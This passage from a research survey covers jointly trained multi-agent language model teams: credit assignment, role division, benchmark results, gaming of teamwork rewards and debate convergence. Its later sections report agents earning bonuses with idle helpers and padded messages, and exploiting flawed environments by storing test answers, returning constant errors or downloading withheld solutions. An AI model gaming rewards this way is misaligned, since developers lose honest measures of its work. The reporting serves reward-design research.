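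Avalon-M1 also used one baseline for all its agents, the practice that Dr. MAS was designed to replace. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that ordinary multi-agent GRPO diverged where Dr. MAS converged. Avalon-M1 still improved over 200 updates. Its large batches may have helped, but Zarov and colleagues did not try the same recipe with small batches throughout.

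### What division of labour did the teams learn?

Training changed both the roles that the CEO created and the way it planned the work.

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in which an agent reviewed a teammate's work | 40% | 67% |
| Hires with reviewing roles | 13% | 26% |
| Hires with lead roles, in software builds | about 1% | 11% |
| Software plans that split the building by component | 71% | 36% |
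| Software plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average rollout also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If agents had kept writing reviews at the same hourly rate, the share of teams with at least one review would still have risen from 40% to about 63%. But the tokens agents used to write and read reviews also rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour, which longer rollouts alone cannot explain.

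The new planning style also appeared on tasks outside training. On three software benchmarks, the share of plans that split the building work by component fell from 62% to 17%. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems, lead roles rose from about 2% to 8% of hires. EdgeBench has a fixed 12-hour limit, so the lengthening deadline is not the only cause of the change.

Lead engineers did more building than managing. They made twice as many tool calls for production work as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another teammate's. In one attempt to write a chess engine, the lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed and listed the remaining failures by the teammate responsible for them. One teammate was working on a variant of chess with shuffled starting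 positions, another on finding checkmates and a third on speed.

A tester who writes no code can have a large effect on the result, even though a count of tool calls or lines of code might make everyone in such a team except the lead look lazy. In one proof task, a prover relied on the claim that if each of the numbers 1 to 5 is coloured in one of two colours, there must be a sum x + y = z, with x and y different, whose three numbers share a colour. A critic refuted it by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted another agent's proof and got full marks. Reviews could also be wrong. In a chemistry task, one agent gave a mistaken correction to a teammate's accurate description of a ring of four carbon atoms, and the teammate had to put it right.

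Each agent writes less code in a larger team. Zarov and colleagues found that the total number of lines grows roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists write about 2.3 times as much as one. The total number of turns grows as N^0.80, or about 5.3 times for eight specialists. Each of the eight therefore takes two-thirds as many turns as a lone specialist but writes only about 30% as much code. Specialization or duplicated work could explain this. The CEO's own code also makes the growth look slower than it is. Many of the tasks have a fixed specification, which limits how much code anyone needs to write. On open-ended tasks, the line-count exponent was 0.66.

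Comparisons between attempts at the same task provide the best evidence against widespread silence. Returns were below average when agents barely coordinated, and also when coordination took more than 40% of working time. Teams with a budget of two to four hires did best when they spent 5–15% of their working time coordinating, and larger teams did best at 15–20%. On average, flat credit therefore discouraged both silence and excessive discussion. Late in training, specialists' reasoning also included plans or offers to help a teammate in nearly 60% of teams, up from 10%, but this helpfulness did not carry over to every social game that Zarov and colleagues tried.

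None of this measures how much each agent contributed. Zarov and colleagues did not rerun teams with one specialist's work removed, so some of the reviewer agents may still have been lazy.

### Did the teams get better results?

Zarov and colleagues compared a team of up to eight hired agents with three alternatives, all using the same trained model. The first was an ordinary single agent. The second was a single agent that had to keep working until it wrote as many tokens as the whole team. The third was eight agents that worked without communicating, after which another copy of the model read their attempts and chose an answer. The last row averages the scores on the 14 benchmarks on which they tried every method.

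| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Team (%) | Single agent, matched tokens (%) | Eight agents and a selector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Financial analysis (FrontierFinance) | 38.1 | 42.5 | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
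| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Mean of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

The team's gains over the single agent are large on proofs and professional work, but most of them come from writing more. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the single agent, extra tokens recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain. Jha and colleagues put the figure at three fifths, but the scores that Zarov and colleagues published give four fifths. That figure still favors the team because it leaves out the three benchmarks where the team did worse. Across all 14, extra tokens recovered about nine tenths of the pooled gain.

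The results across tasks fit the idea that teams help when the work can be divided. JobBench scores rose with the budget, from 30.3% with two hires to 34.2% with four and 37.0% with eight. Proofs need fewer agents, and the score peaked at 45.2% with four hires. On tasks where one lucky attempt is enough, such as finding an obscure fact, eight separate agents did better than the team.

The losses on coding fit poorly with the account of lead engineers, since the teams reorganized themselves so thoroughly in software. The team solved six fewer of the 89 command-line tasks than the single agent and two fewer of the 51 repairs. Those differences are small enough to be luck, and a team of two hires solved four more repairs than the single agent. But even on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from scratch as in training, the score was only slightly higher with a team (31.2%) than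 without one (30.6%). The new division of labour may have helped teams work together without making a team better than one agent.

### Sooner, if not better

The team's clearest advantage is speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated how long each method would take without hardware queues, counting only the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order. A proof took the team 48 minutes, while the single agent with matched tokens took 132 minutes. On average, the team took about a third as long as that agent and just over half as long as the eight separate agents, whose final result had to wait for the slowest attempt and then for the selector.

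On 11 of the 12 benchmarks in this comparison, the team wrote four to eight times as many tokens as the ordinary single agent, so it does not save computing. It also needs enough hardware to run its members at the same time. On HealthBench, whose questions take less than three minutes, the team took three times as long as the single agent because of hiring and coordination.

The same trade-off appears under deadlines. When Zarov and colleagues gave each method a fixed time to research the DRACO questions, the single agent was ahead after three minutes and the team was ahead at five, ten and twenty. On EdgeBench, teams allowed up to two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, although their final lead was about one percentage point. A team allowed up to eight hires never overtook it.

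### What would a single agent have learned?

These comparisons change only how the model runs after training. Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train a single agent for as long on the same tasks. About 90% of Avalon-M1-Mini's training tokens came from teams, so the single agent in the table had mostly learned to work with others. A model trained entirely alone might have done better.

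The effect of joint training on teamwork is also hard to isolate. The average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it, but this average combines single agents with teams of three sizes, so the model could have improved at the tasks without improving at cooperating. Two models without this training did worse as teams than as single agents on 12 of the 16 benchmarks each, while Avalon-M1-Mini did better as a team on 12. This suggests working in such a team takes some learning, but the other models may have been unfamiliar with the tools.

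Jha and colleagues ran several of the missing controls on a much smaller scale. Their agents are identical copies of a small model with no leader and no roles, and the team succeeds if any one of them finds the answer. All agents get equal credit, and the penalty for token use applies to the whole team, so that penalty gives no agent a reason to free-ride.

In one task, each of four agents holds a private number and the team has to list all four in order. The team's success rate rose from 1.6% before training to 93.2% after it. Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every agent sent its number to everyone exactly once. This is the most direct evidence that one common reward can get silent agents to communicate, because the experiment tracked whether each agent sent its number, and no agent could succeed without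 the others' numbers.

A control team, in which each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, reached just 12.5%, and many of its agents stopped sending anything. Agents gained nothing by sharing, and the training formula put them at a slight disadvantage if they did, because it compared each agent with a group that included its teammates. Helping them raised the baseline that the agent had to beat.

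The other task was to find the exit of a maze, which any agent can do alone. Here the results depended much more on what the agents knew before reinforcement learning.

| Four agents | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Team with messages | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Team with messages, individual rewards | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Team without messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Agents trained alone | 81.8 | 80.2 |
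| Team with messages, no demonstrations | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Agents trained alone, no demonstrations | 12.0 | 15.1 |

The team beat four agents trained alone with the same number of rollouts by 9.4 points, a comparison that Avalon-M1 lacks. That lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a 7.3-point lead with six agents was. The gap between teams with and without messages was larger but is less informative, because both teams started from a model that had practised with messages. The team without messages was therefore in an unfamiliar situation.

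Jha and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on scripted examples of agents dividing up a maze, and this produced most of the benefit of messages before reinforcement learning began. Without those examples, the team did no better than agents trained alone. So flat credit taught agents to share from scratch when one silent agent could ruin the result, but mainly improved sharing they had already learned when an agent could succeed without help. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences might change in a repeat.

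### Would individual credit have done better?

Avalon-M1 and *s³* show that a team can learn without per-agent credit, but neither includes a version trained with it, so they don't show whether it would have helped. The direct comparisons come from small teams. When Deshmukh and colleagues rewarded four agents for agreeing on the right answer to a science question, the final reward was 0.91 with COSAC's per-agent credit and 0.84 with flat credit. The gap is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two results are independent. Per-agent credit had a clearer advantage while the agents were still learning. In mathematics, C3's lead was large only with short messages.

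Faster learning would be valuable at Avalon-M1's scale, where a single update can use 14,400 rollouts of up to five hours each. But C3's reruns would take a great deal of compute in a five-hour build with nine agents and a shared workspace. COSAC avoids reruns but requires agents to act in a fixed order, while Avalon-M1's agents act whenever they are ready. For teams like this, flat credit with large batches may be the practical choice, even if agents would learn more from each rollout with individual credit.

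## How do trained teams game measures of teamwork?

Agents rewarded only for results get no credit for merely looking like a team. But agents that never try working together can't get better at it, so some developers also reward teamwork itself, for instance with a bonus for creating helpers or sending messages. For the same reason, Avalon-M1 penalizes its CEO for hiring no one, but the CEO can avoid the penalty by hiring an agent that does nothing. Any measure that counts signs of teamwork rather than its results can be gamed in this way.

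### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

Moonshot's Kimi Team describes two opposite problems in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator does everything itself although it could create helpers. In *spurious parallelism*, it creates many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task, which raises the measures of parallel work but doesn't improve the result.

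As with the football player who stops shooting, training discourages delegation before the orchestrator becomes good at it. Moonshot therefore added two terms to the reward:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the score for the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating helpers, and r_finish rewards it when the helpers complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, a process called *annealing*, so by the end only the task score counts.

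Moonshot labels r_parallel an "instantiation reward", meaning that it rewards the creation of helpers, so a model can earn it through spurious parallelism. Zhang instead describes it as a reward for genuine speedup, which idle helpers could not earn. In its announcement of the model, Kimi calls serial collapse a common failure. Moonshot designed r_finish specifically to prevent spurious parallelism, which suggests that spurious parallelism occurred in training but doesn't show how often.

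Only the orchestrator learned from this reward. Moonshot froze the helpers, which were earlier versions of the model, partly because the final result doesn't show which of them did well. Freezing the helpers also keeps them from learning to game the reward by stopping early and reporting success, but the orchestrator can still learn to hand out easy subtasks.

### A bonus for doing worse

Suppose an orchestrator solves 60% of its tasks when it works alone, 55% when it wastes effort creating idle helpers, and 70% when it divides the work well. The training program adds 0.20 to its reward for creating helpers and another 0.10 if they complete their subtasks. These numbers are invented, but the reward structure is Moonshot's.

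| What the orchestrator does | Task score only | With the bonus for helpers | With the completion bonus too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates helpers that never finish | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Creates helpers with trivial subtasks | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Divides the work well | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With the bonus for helpers, creating idle ones earns 0.15 more than working alone, although the team solves fewer tasks. Dividing the work well earns the most in every column, so an orchestrator that could already do this would gain nothing by creating idle helpers. But dividing work well takes practice, and creating an idle helper takes only one tool call, so the orchestrator will probably learn to create idle helpers first.

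The completion bonus makes finished subtasks more rewarding than unfinished ones. But the orchestrator gets the first bonus whether or not the subtasks are finished, so creating helpers that never finish still earns more reward than working alone. Giving the 0.20 bonus only for completed subtasks would fix this. Neither version stops the orchestrator from creating trivial subtasks. A helper that only has to repeat the question will complete its subtask every time, so the orchestrator earns 0.85 for work that adds nothing.

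### Counting only the longest path

Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, using a measure that it calls *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and then waits for the slowest of any helpers it has started:

Critical steps = Σ_t [ S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ]

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by helper i.

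Suppose a task takes one agent 60 steps. An orchestrator that divides it well might spend five steps planning, one step creating three helpers that work for 20, 15 and 18 steps, and six steps combining their results. That is 65 steps of work but only 5 + (1 + 20) + 6 = 32 critical steps, because only the longest-running helper counts. If the orchestrator instead creates idle helpers that each stop after two steps, and then does the task itself, it needs (1 + 2) + 60 = 63 critical steps. Under a limit of 50 critical steps, only the team that divides the work finishes.

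The limit has this effect only if it is tight. With a limit of 100, all three attempts would finish, and the idle helpers would still earn their bonus. According to Kimi, extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the critical path. That is true of the measure alone, but a reward that also includes a bonus for creating helpers gives the orchestrator another incentive to create them.

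The number of critical steps also doesn't reflect the cost of computing. In the example, the orchestrator could start ten more helpers in the same stage, each working for 20 steps, without adding any critical steps. The developer would pay for 200 more steps of work, all of which might be useless.

### What happens when the bonus fades?

Once the shrinking bonus for helpers falls below 0.05, a quarter of its original size, idle helpers earn the orchestrator less reward than working alone. If the orchestrator has learned to divide work well by then, it will keep doing so, because that earns 0.70 without any bonus. If it hasn't, working alone is the highest-scoring option it has learned. Zhang warns that an orchestrator can fall back into serial collapse at this stage, and says that removing the bonus gradually makes this less likely. Moonshot has not published its exact schedule, and Zhang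 found no principled method in the literature for choosing one.

The orchestrator may also keep creating idle helpers after the bonus is removed. Suppose idle helpers lower the success rate from 60% to 55%. Detecting that difference, by the same threshold of two standard errors as in the hint example, takes about 780 rollouts with idle helpers and 780 in which the orchestrator works alone. If it works alone in only 1% of rollouts by the time the bonus is removed, about 39,000 rollouts are needed in total. If idle helpers don't lower the success rate at all, training on the task score won't discourage the orchestrator from creating them.

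### Did Kimi learn real teamwork?

The finished model did better with helpers than without them on the three benchmarks in *Kimi K2.5*. BrowseComp tests finding hard-to-find facts online, WideSearch tests gathering many pieces of information, and Moonshot built the third.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone (%) | Kimi K2.5 with helpers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
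| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Idle helpers could not have produced these gains, or the gain in speed on WideSearch, where the single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long to reach the same score. So at least some helpers did useful work. The results don't show what share did, or which reward term was responsible, and Moonshot designed its own benchmark to favour parallel work. The average number of helpers working at once also rose during training. If it kept rising after the bonus had faded, that would suggest the orchestrator used helpers because they improved its results on the task, but we can't tell without the bonus's schedule.

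*SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as orchestrators and measures their *parallelism rate* and *parallelism gain*. The rate is the average number of helpers running at the same time. The gain is the time the work would have taken one step after another, divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the models tested, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. This shows that counting active helpers is a poor way to measure the time they save. It is not evidence of gaming, since a team can run many helpers without gaming the measure and still spend most of its time waiting for the slowest one.

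Even the gain can mislead if it counts duplicated work. Suppose four helpers each do the same ten-minute job. They would take 40 minutes one after another but take ten in parallel, so the gain is 4. However, a single agent doing the job once would also have finished in ten minutes. A better measure compares the team's time with the time one agent needs for the task.

### Padded messages, needless tool calls and friendly judges

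Teams can game other rewards for teamwork in different ways. Zhang lists several and states that published work has reported each one and directly measured at least two, but does not say which two.

| Failure | What the reward pays for | How Zhang describes the evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded messages | A judge's score for each message | Observed in debate-style teams | Reward the outcome of the debate |
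| Needless tool calls | Each successful call | A general pattern, with no specific case | Make the reward depend on the task's result |
| Judge drift | Approval from a related model | A mechanism, with benchmarks that can detect it | Train the judge against a formal checker |

Of these three failures, the survey clearly presents only padded messages as observed, and it gives no rates for any of them.

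An agent pads its messages when a judge scores each one separately. If every message that raises a new point earns 0.1, an agent with one good objection can split it into five messages and earn 0.5. The solver learns no more from the five messages than it would from one. Zhang describes a similar trick in which orchestrators copy a helper's summary word for word into their own record, so they appear to make progress without adding information.

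Teams can game rewards for tool calls in the same way, by making needless calls. Rewarding calls only when the team solves the task keeps it from earning reward by making calls instead of solving the task, but it may still earn more by making extra calls along the way. If each successful call in a correct rollout adds 0.01 to the reward, 20 pointless searches add 0.20. SHARP avoids this by rewarding the share of calls that are valid instead of the number of valid calls.

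A judge poses a different problem when it is a language model from the same family as the agents. Zhang worries that the two may drift together until the judge's approval no longer indicates quality. For example, a judge that favors long answers will reward agents for writing them, and training the judge further on those answers may strengthen its preference. Freezing the judge keeps the preference from growing, but agents are still rewarded for long answers. A developer can detect both problems by regularly comparing the judge's scores with trusted grades on the same answers. As a remedy, Zhang cites CriticLean, which trains a judge of mathematical statements using Lean, a program that checks whether formal mathematics is valid, but most teamwork has no equivalent checker.

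Rewards for agreement can also go wrong, since agents can earn them by agreeing on a wrong answer.

Zhang hypothesizes that adding more such rewards may reduce a method's benefits, because each one gives the agents something else to exploit. In the survey, methods with many extra rewards usually report smaller improvements over their own baselines than methods with few. This evidence is weak because the methods use different tasks and baselines. A method might also need extra rewards because its tasks are harder.

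Some of the measures that Zhang proposes for evaluation would catch these tricks. One is the share of helpers' actions that are relevant to the task, which would be close to zero for idle helpers. Another is the share of messages that repeat what an agent has already written. But both measures need a judge to decide what counts as relevant or repeated. If the judge is a language model and the measure becomes part of the reward, agents can learn to game it too.

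### DeepSeek's collaboration bonus

DeepSeek also rewards teamwork directly. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company trained its model to work in teams with a reward that combined the task score, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for taking too long. To calculate the time taken, the training program maps which events had to wait for which others, assigns each event a time based on its tokens and tool use, and adds up the times along the longest chain of dependent events.

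The penalty discourages teamwork only when it makes others wait, so agents can still add useless teamwork that delays nobody. Suppose one teammate works for 40 minutes and another finishes after 15. The second can spend the remaining 25 minutes sending messages or delegating pointless subtasks without lengthening the longest chain. If the bonus counts messages, the extra ones increase the reward.

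DeepSeek's preliminary results show teams doing better than single agents at every deadline. On ProgramBench, 30.0% of the teams' attempts came close to a full solution within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for single agents. After one hour, the figures were 13.6% and 12.8%. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of software tasks, teams scored 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents 28.2%. The teams therefore did more than appear to cooperate. But DeepSeek compared the best team and single-agent setups it had found and matched them only on time, so the teams may have used far more computing. It doesn't report results for a version trained without the bonus, so the bonus may have helped, made no difference, or led to padding that didn't erase the teams' lead.

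### When a small speed bonus takes over

The clearest measurements of this kind of gaming come from a single model that divides its own reasoning. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to split a mathematics problem into parts and work on them in parallel threads, which have no access to one another's output until they finish. The threads have no lasting roles, so they are not a team of agents, but like the agents in Avalon-M1, they share one set of weights and receive the same advantage.

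A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus for parallel work, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The bonus is

min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − (tokens on the longest path / total tokens)

If the model writes everything in sequence, the longest path contains every token, so η is 0. The bonus reaches its maximum of 0.2 when the longest path contains at most 60% of the tokens.

Giving the bonus only for correct answers helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to create idle helpers. In the earlier example, creating them would still yield a reward of 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66, compared with 0.60 for working alone. A model can also raise η by writing useless text. If its longest path has 6,000 tokens, adding 4,000 useless tokens in other threads gets it the full bonus without saving any time.

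Whether the model did this seems to have depended on GRPO dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts all give the correct answer, two with a speed bonus of 0.10 and two with 0.12. The rewards are 1.10, 1.10, 1.12 and 1.12, with a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, so a 0.02 difference in the bonus matters as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would if two rollouts had failed. Without the division, the advantages are only −0.01 and +0.01.

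Lian and colleagues tried both versions on the AIME24 competition problems. The last column is η calculated from the average lengths.

| Training | Correct (%) | Total tokens | Tokens on the longest path | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threads | 78.3 | 19,400 | 19,400 | 0 |
| Threads, dividing by the standard deviation | 74.8 | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.38 |
| Threads, without dividing | 79.9 | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.20 |

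With the division, the model wrote 55% more text than the model without threads, shortened the longest path by only 4% and got fewer answers right. Yet its η was close to 0.4, the value that earns the full bonus. It scored almost twice as well on the measure of parallel work as the version in the last row, although it was slower and less accurate. Some of the extra text may have come from real attempts that failed, but we would expect this result if the model were gaming the bonus.

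The model in the last row also earned a bonus for parallel work and could have raised it by adding pointless threads, but it wrote only 9% more text than the model without threads and shortened the longest path by 13%. A bonus for parallel work therefore doesn't always lead to padding, at least when the bonus is small and correct answers are easy to check. However, Lian and colleagues report only one result for each version, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training. Spreading the threads over four processors also saved only a modest amount of time, reducing the average on 50 problems from 162 to 142 seconds.

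### Gaming the task instead

Teams can also game the score for the task itself. Zarov and colleagues checked Avalon-M1's training records for signs of this every one to three days, examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. During training, they made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. Some of these fixes addressed broken tasks rather than cheating.

The most common flaw, found in 60 environments, was that the environment revealed the answer, for example in an error message. In others, agents could find the solution in the task's files, use an existing program when the task was to write one from scratch, or store the answers to known tests in a table. One such table scored 1,247 on a task where the best honest attempt scored 289. Some tasks gave a high score for always returning the same answer. In one, an agent could earn 75% of the best honest score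 by reporting an error every time, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

None of these tricks requires a teammate. DeepSeek often saw similar behaviour in its own training, including attempts to get answers from the servers that supply software packages. The Avalon-M1 audit is therefore strong evidence that trained teams exploit badly designed tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether working as a team makes this more likely. Flat credit could make exploits spread faster, since one agent's discovery raises the advantage of everything its teammates wrote, but testing this would require training a single agent on the same flawed tasks.

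When developers fixed one flaw, agents often found another to exploit. After Avalon-M1's developers removed the solutions from the files for one set of software repair tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded them from the internet instead. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Zarov and colleagues added tests to catch tasks that reward a constant answer. In these tests, a program submits an empty or fixed answer and must score about zero. Developers could test a teamwork bonus similarly by running a team whose helpers do nothing and checking that it earns no more than its orchestrator would alone. The bonus in the earlier example would fail this test, because the team with idle helpers earns 0.75 and the orchestrator alone earns 0.60.

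## Why do agents agree too soon, and what does training for agreement do?

A team can agree more, or add more helpers, without its answers getting better. Even models that haven't been jointly trained often converge on one answer when they debate a question, without working out which of them was right. We therefore need to know what debate does to such teams before asking what training for agreement adds.

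### Six right majorities lost, five wrong ones repaired

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of one model answer multiple-choice questions separately, then revise their answers over three rounds, seeing one another's current answers each time. A *collapse* is a majority that was right before the debate and wrong after it, and a *correction* is the reverse. None of the models had trained together. The table shows 200 debates between copies of GLM-4.6.

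| Majority before debate | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Wrong | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Debate changed 11 majorities, but accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Debate made 6 of 152 correct majorities wrong (3.9%) and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones (10.4%). It was more than twice as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a correct one, but the team still ended with one fewer correct answer because about three times as many majorities started out correct as wrong.

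If p is the share of majorities that start out right, c the collapse rate and k the correction rate, debate changes accuracy by

(1 − p)k − pc

At these rates, debate leaves accuracy unchanged when about 73% of majorities start out right. If only half had started out right, the same rates would have raised accuracy by about three points. A net loss of one question could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that debate harms GLM-4.6.

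In a larger set of 6,525 debates between copies of open models, Li and colleagues counted 251 collapses and 804 corrections, so debate raised accuracy by 8.5 points. The collapse rate varied widely between models: a DeepSeek model lost none of its correct majorities, while one version of Qwen lost 48%. A model's willingness to change its answers does not predict collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Claude lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5%.

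Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reduced both its collapse rate, from 3.1% to 2.2%, and its correction rate, from 16.0% to 12.2%.

Debate also breaks ties, a benefit that counting collapses and corrections can miss. On hard competition mathematics, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 72 correct majorities and corrected only 22 wrong ones, yet accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.4%. Another 207 questions started without a majority, and debate must have settled at least 91 of them correctly.

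Agents might also change their answers simply because they get a second look at the question. To test this, Li and colleagues had each agent revise its answer after seeing only its own previous response. In 12 multiple-choice settings, this self-revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, but most of the gap came from ties. If each tie is given the expected score of a random choice among the tied answers, self-revision ranges from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate.

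### Why does the lone dissenter give in?

A team can agree more without becoming more accurate if dissenters give in whether or not they are right. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) found this in untrained teams of language models answering medical questions (*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*). Three copies of a model, acting as different specialists, each analysed a question and voted. A coordinator summarized their analyses, and each specialist read the summary and voted again. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

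| Measure | Before consultation (%) | After consultation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 81.2 | 96.8 |
| Accuracy of unanimous votes | 89.9 | 84.5 |
| Questions with a unanimous wrong vote | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Accuracy of the team's answer | 84.1 | 83.3 |

The team made about as many mistakes as before, but most were now unanimous. Across three models and two exams, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong vote rose from 5–19% to 8–30%.

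When the first vote was two to one, dissenters that were wrong switched to the majority's answer 76% of the time, and those that were right switched 72% of the time, so being right made very little difference. In a variant without the report, where agents read one another's full analyses, dissenters that were right still switched about two thirds of the time.

This makes agreement much less useful as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose we pick one right and one wrong answer at random and guess that the one with more votes is right, tossing a coin if they tie. This guess would be correct 69% of the time using the votes cast before consultation, but only 54% of the time using the later votes, barely better than chance. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a team that became just as unanimous, but where only dissenters who were wrong gave in, the guess was correct 66% of the time. So agreement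 can increase greatly and remain informative, as long as agents change their minds for good reasons.

### The same answer for incompatible reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while disagreeing about why it is right. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says it stimulates a receptor in the heart, another says it blocks a different receptor, and the third says it blocks an enzyme. Only the second is right, but a vote on the answer would be unanimous.

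Wang and Yang measured how common this is in untrained teams of three. Their program splits each explanation into steps and pairs each step with the closest one from another agent that gave the same answer. It then measures how similar the paired steps are and whether they contradict each other. In debates between copies of Qwen2.5-72B on medical exam questions, the share of contradictory pairs fell from 10.4% to 3.5%, but the paired steps also became slightly less similar, with the similarity score falling from 0.801 to 0.787. On questions with more answer options, similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769.

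The drop in contradictions may not be real, because the measure leaves out questions on which no two agents agree, which were about 15% of questions after debate. Under the worst-case assumption about those questions, contradictions would be more common after debate than among agents that never communicated. The finding that debate did not bring the explanations closer together holds up better under the same assumption.

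### Requiring reasons and knowing when to stop

A developer can try to prevent premature agreement without training. Wang and Yang propose the Grounded Debate Protocol, a set of instructions that requires each agent to write a *claim* and a *ground* for it, such as a named medical fact or guideline. During the debate, the agent must also take a *stance* on a teammate's claim by agreeing with it, disagreeing with it or extending it, and give a reason. It may change its answer only if it sees a more convincing ground or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

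With these instructions, similarity on the exam questions rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during debate. However, agents that have to name facts in a fixed format and respond to one another's claims will probably write more similar text even if they reason no better. The agents could also base their answers on the same false claim. Contradictions remained more common than after ordinary debate (9.8% against 3.5%), which might be a good sign if the instructions kept real disagreements visible. Counting collapses and corrections with and without the instructions would show whether they help dissenters keep their answers when they are right.

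Another approach is to stop the debate early. Skipping debate entirely would have prevented all 251 collapses in the larger set but lost all 804 corrections, which is worthwhile only if a collapse does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a correction does good. Li and colleagues also tried restoring the first answer whenever the majority changed in the first round of debate, where 59% of the collapses they traced began. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. All of the benefit came from four groups of debates in which collapses were especially common. In the others, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

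Nguyen and colleagues instead held a consultation only when the three agents disagreed in their first vote. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the accuracy from consulting on every question, and the average number of model calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0. The rule skips discussions that are unlikely to help, but dissenters are just as likely to give in when a consultation does take place.

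The reliability of a unanimous first vote also depends on the team. It was right 94% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B on the US exam, but only 64% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of Vietnamese medical questions. With a *calibrated* stopping rule, the developer would measure how often unanimous votes are right on questions with known answers, and let the team stop only when that rate is high enough. With the weaker model, the team might send even its unanimous answers to a doctor. The rule that Nguyen and colleagues tested isn't calibrated, because it treats unanimity the same way for every model.

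Their results do support using the first votes to decide which answers a doctor should review. When Qwen3-32B answered the 80% of exam questions with the most agreement, 10.2% of its answers were wrong if the program ranked questions by the first votes and 15.5% if it used the later votes. Without ranking, the error rate was 16.7%. A simple vote among five separate answers from one model was more accurate than the full consultation (86.3% against 83.3%) and needed fewer calls.

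### Training on the team's own majority

If agents already give in too easily, rewarding them for agreement might make the problem worse. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answer a problem, read one another's answers and then answer again. The most common final answer becomes the training target, and the program never checks it against a known solution.

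The researchers tried several ways to train on this target. One uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each new answer that matches the majority and 0 for any other. Another uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which compares pairs of complete responses, reasoning included, and makes the one that ended in the majority's answer more likely relative to the one that didn't.

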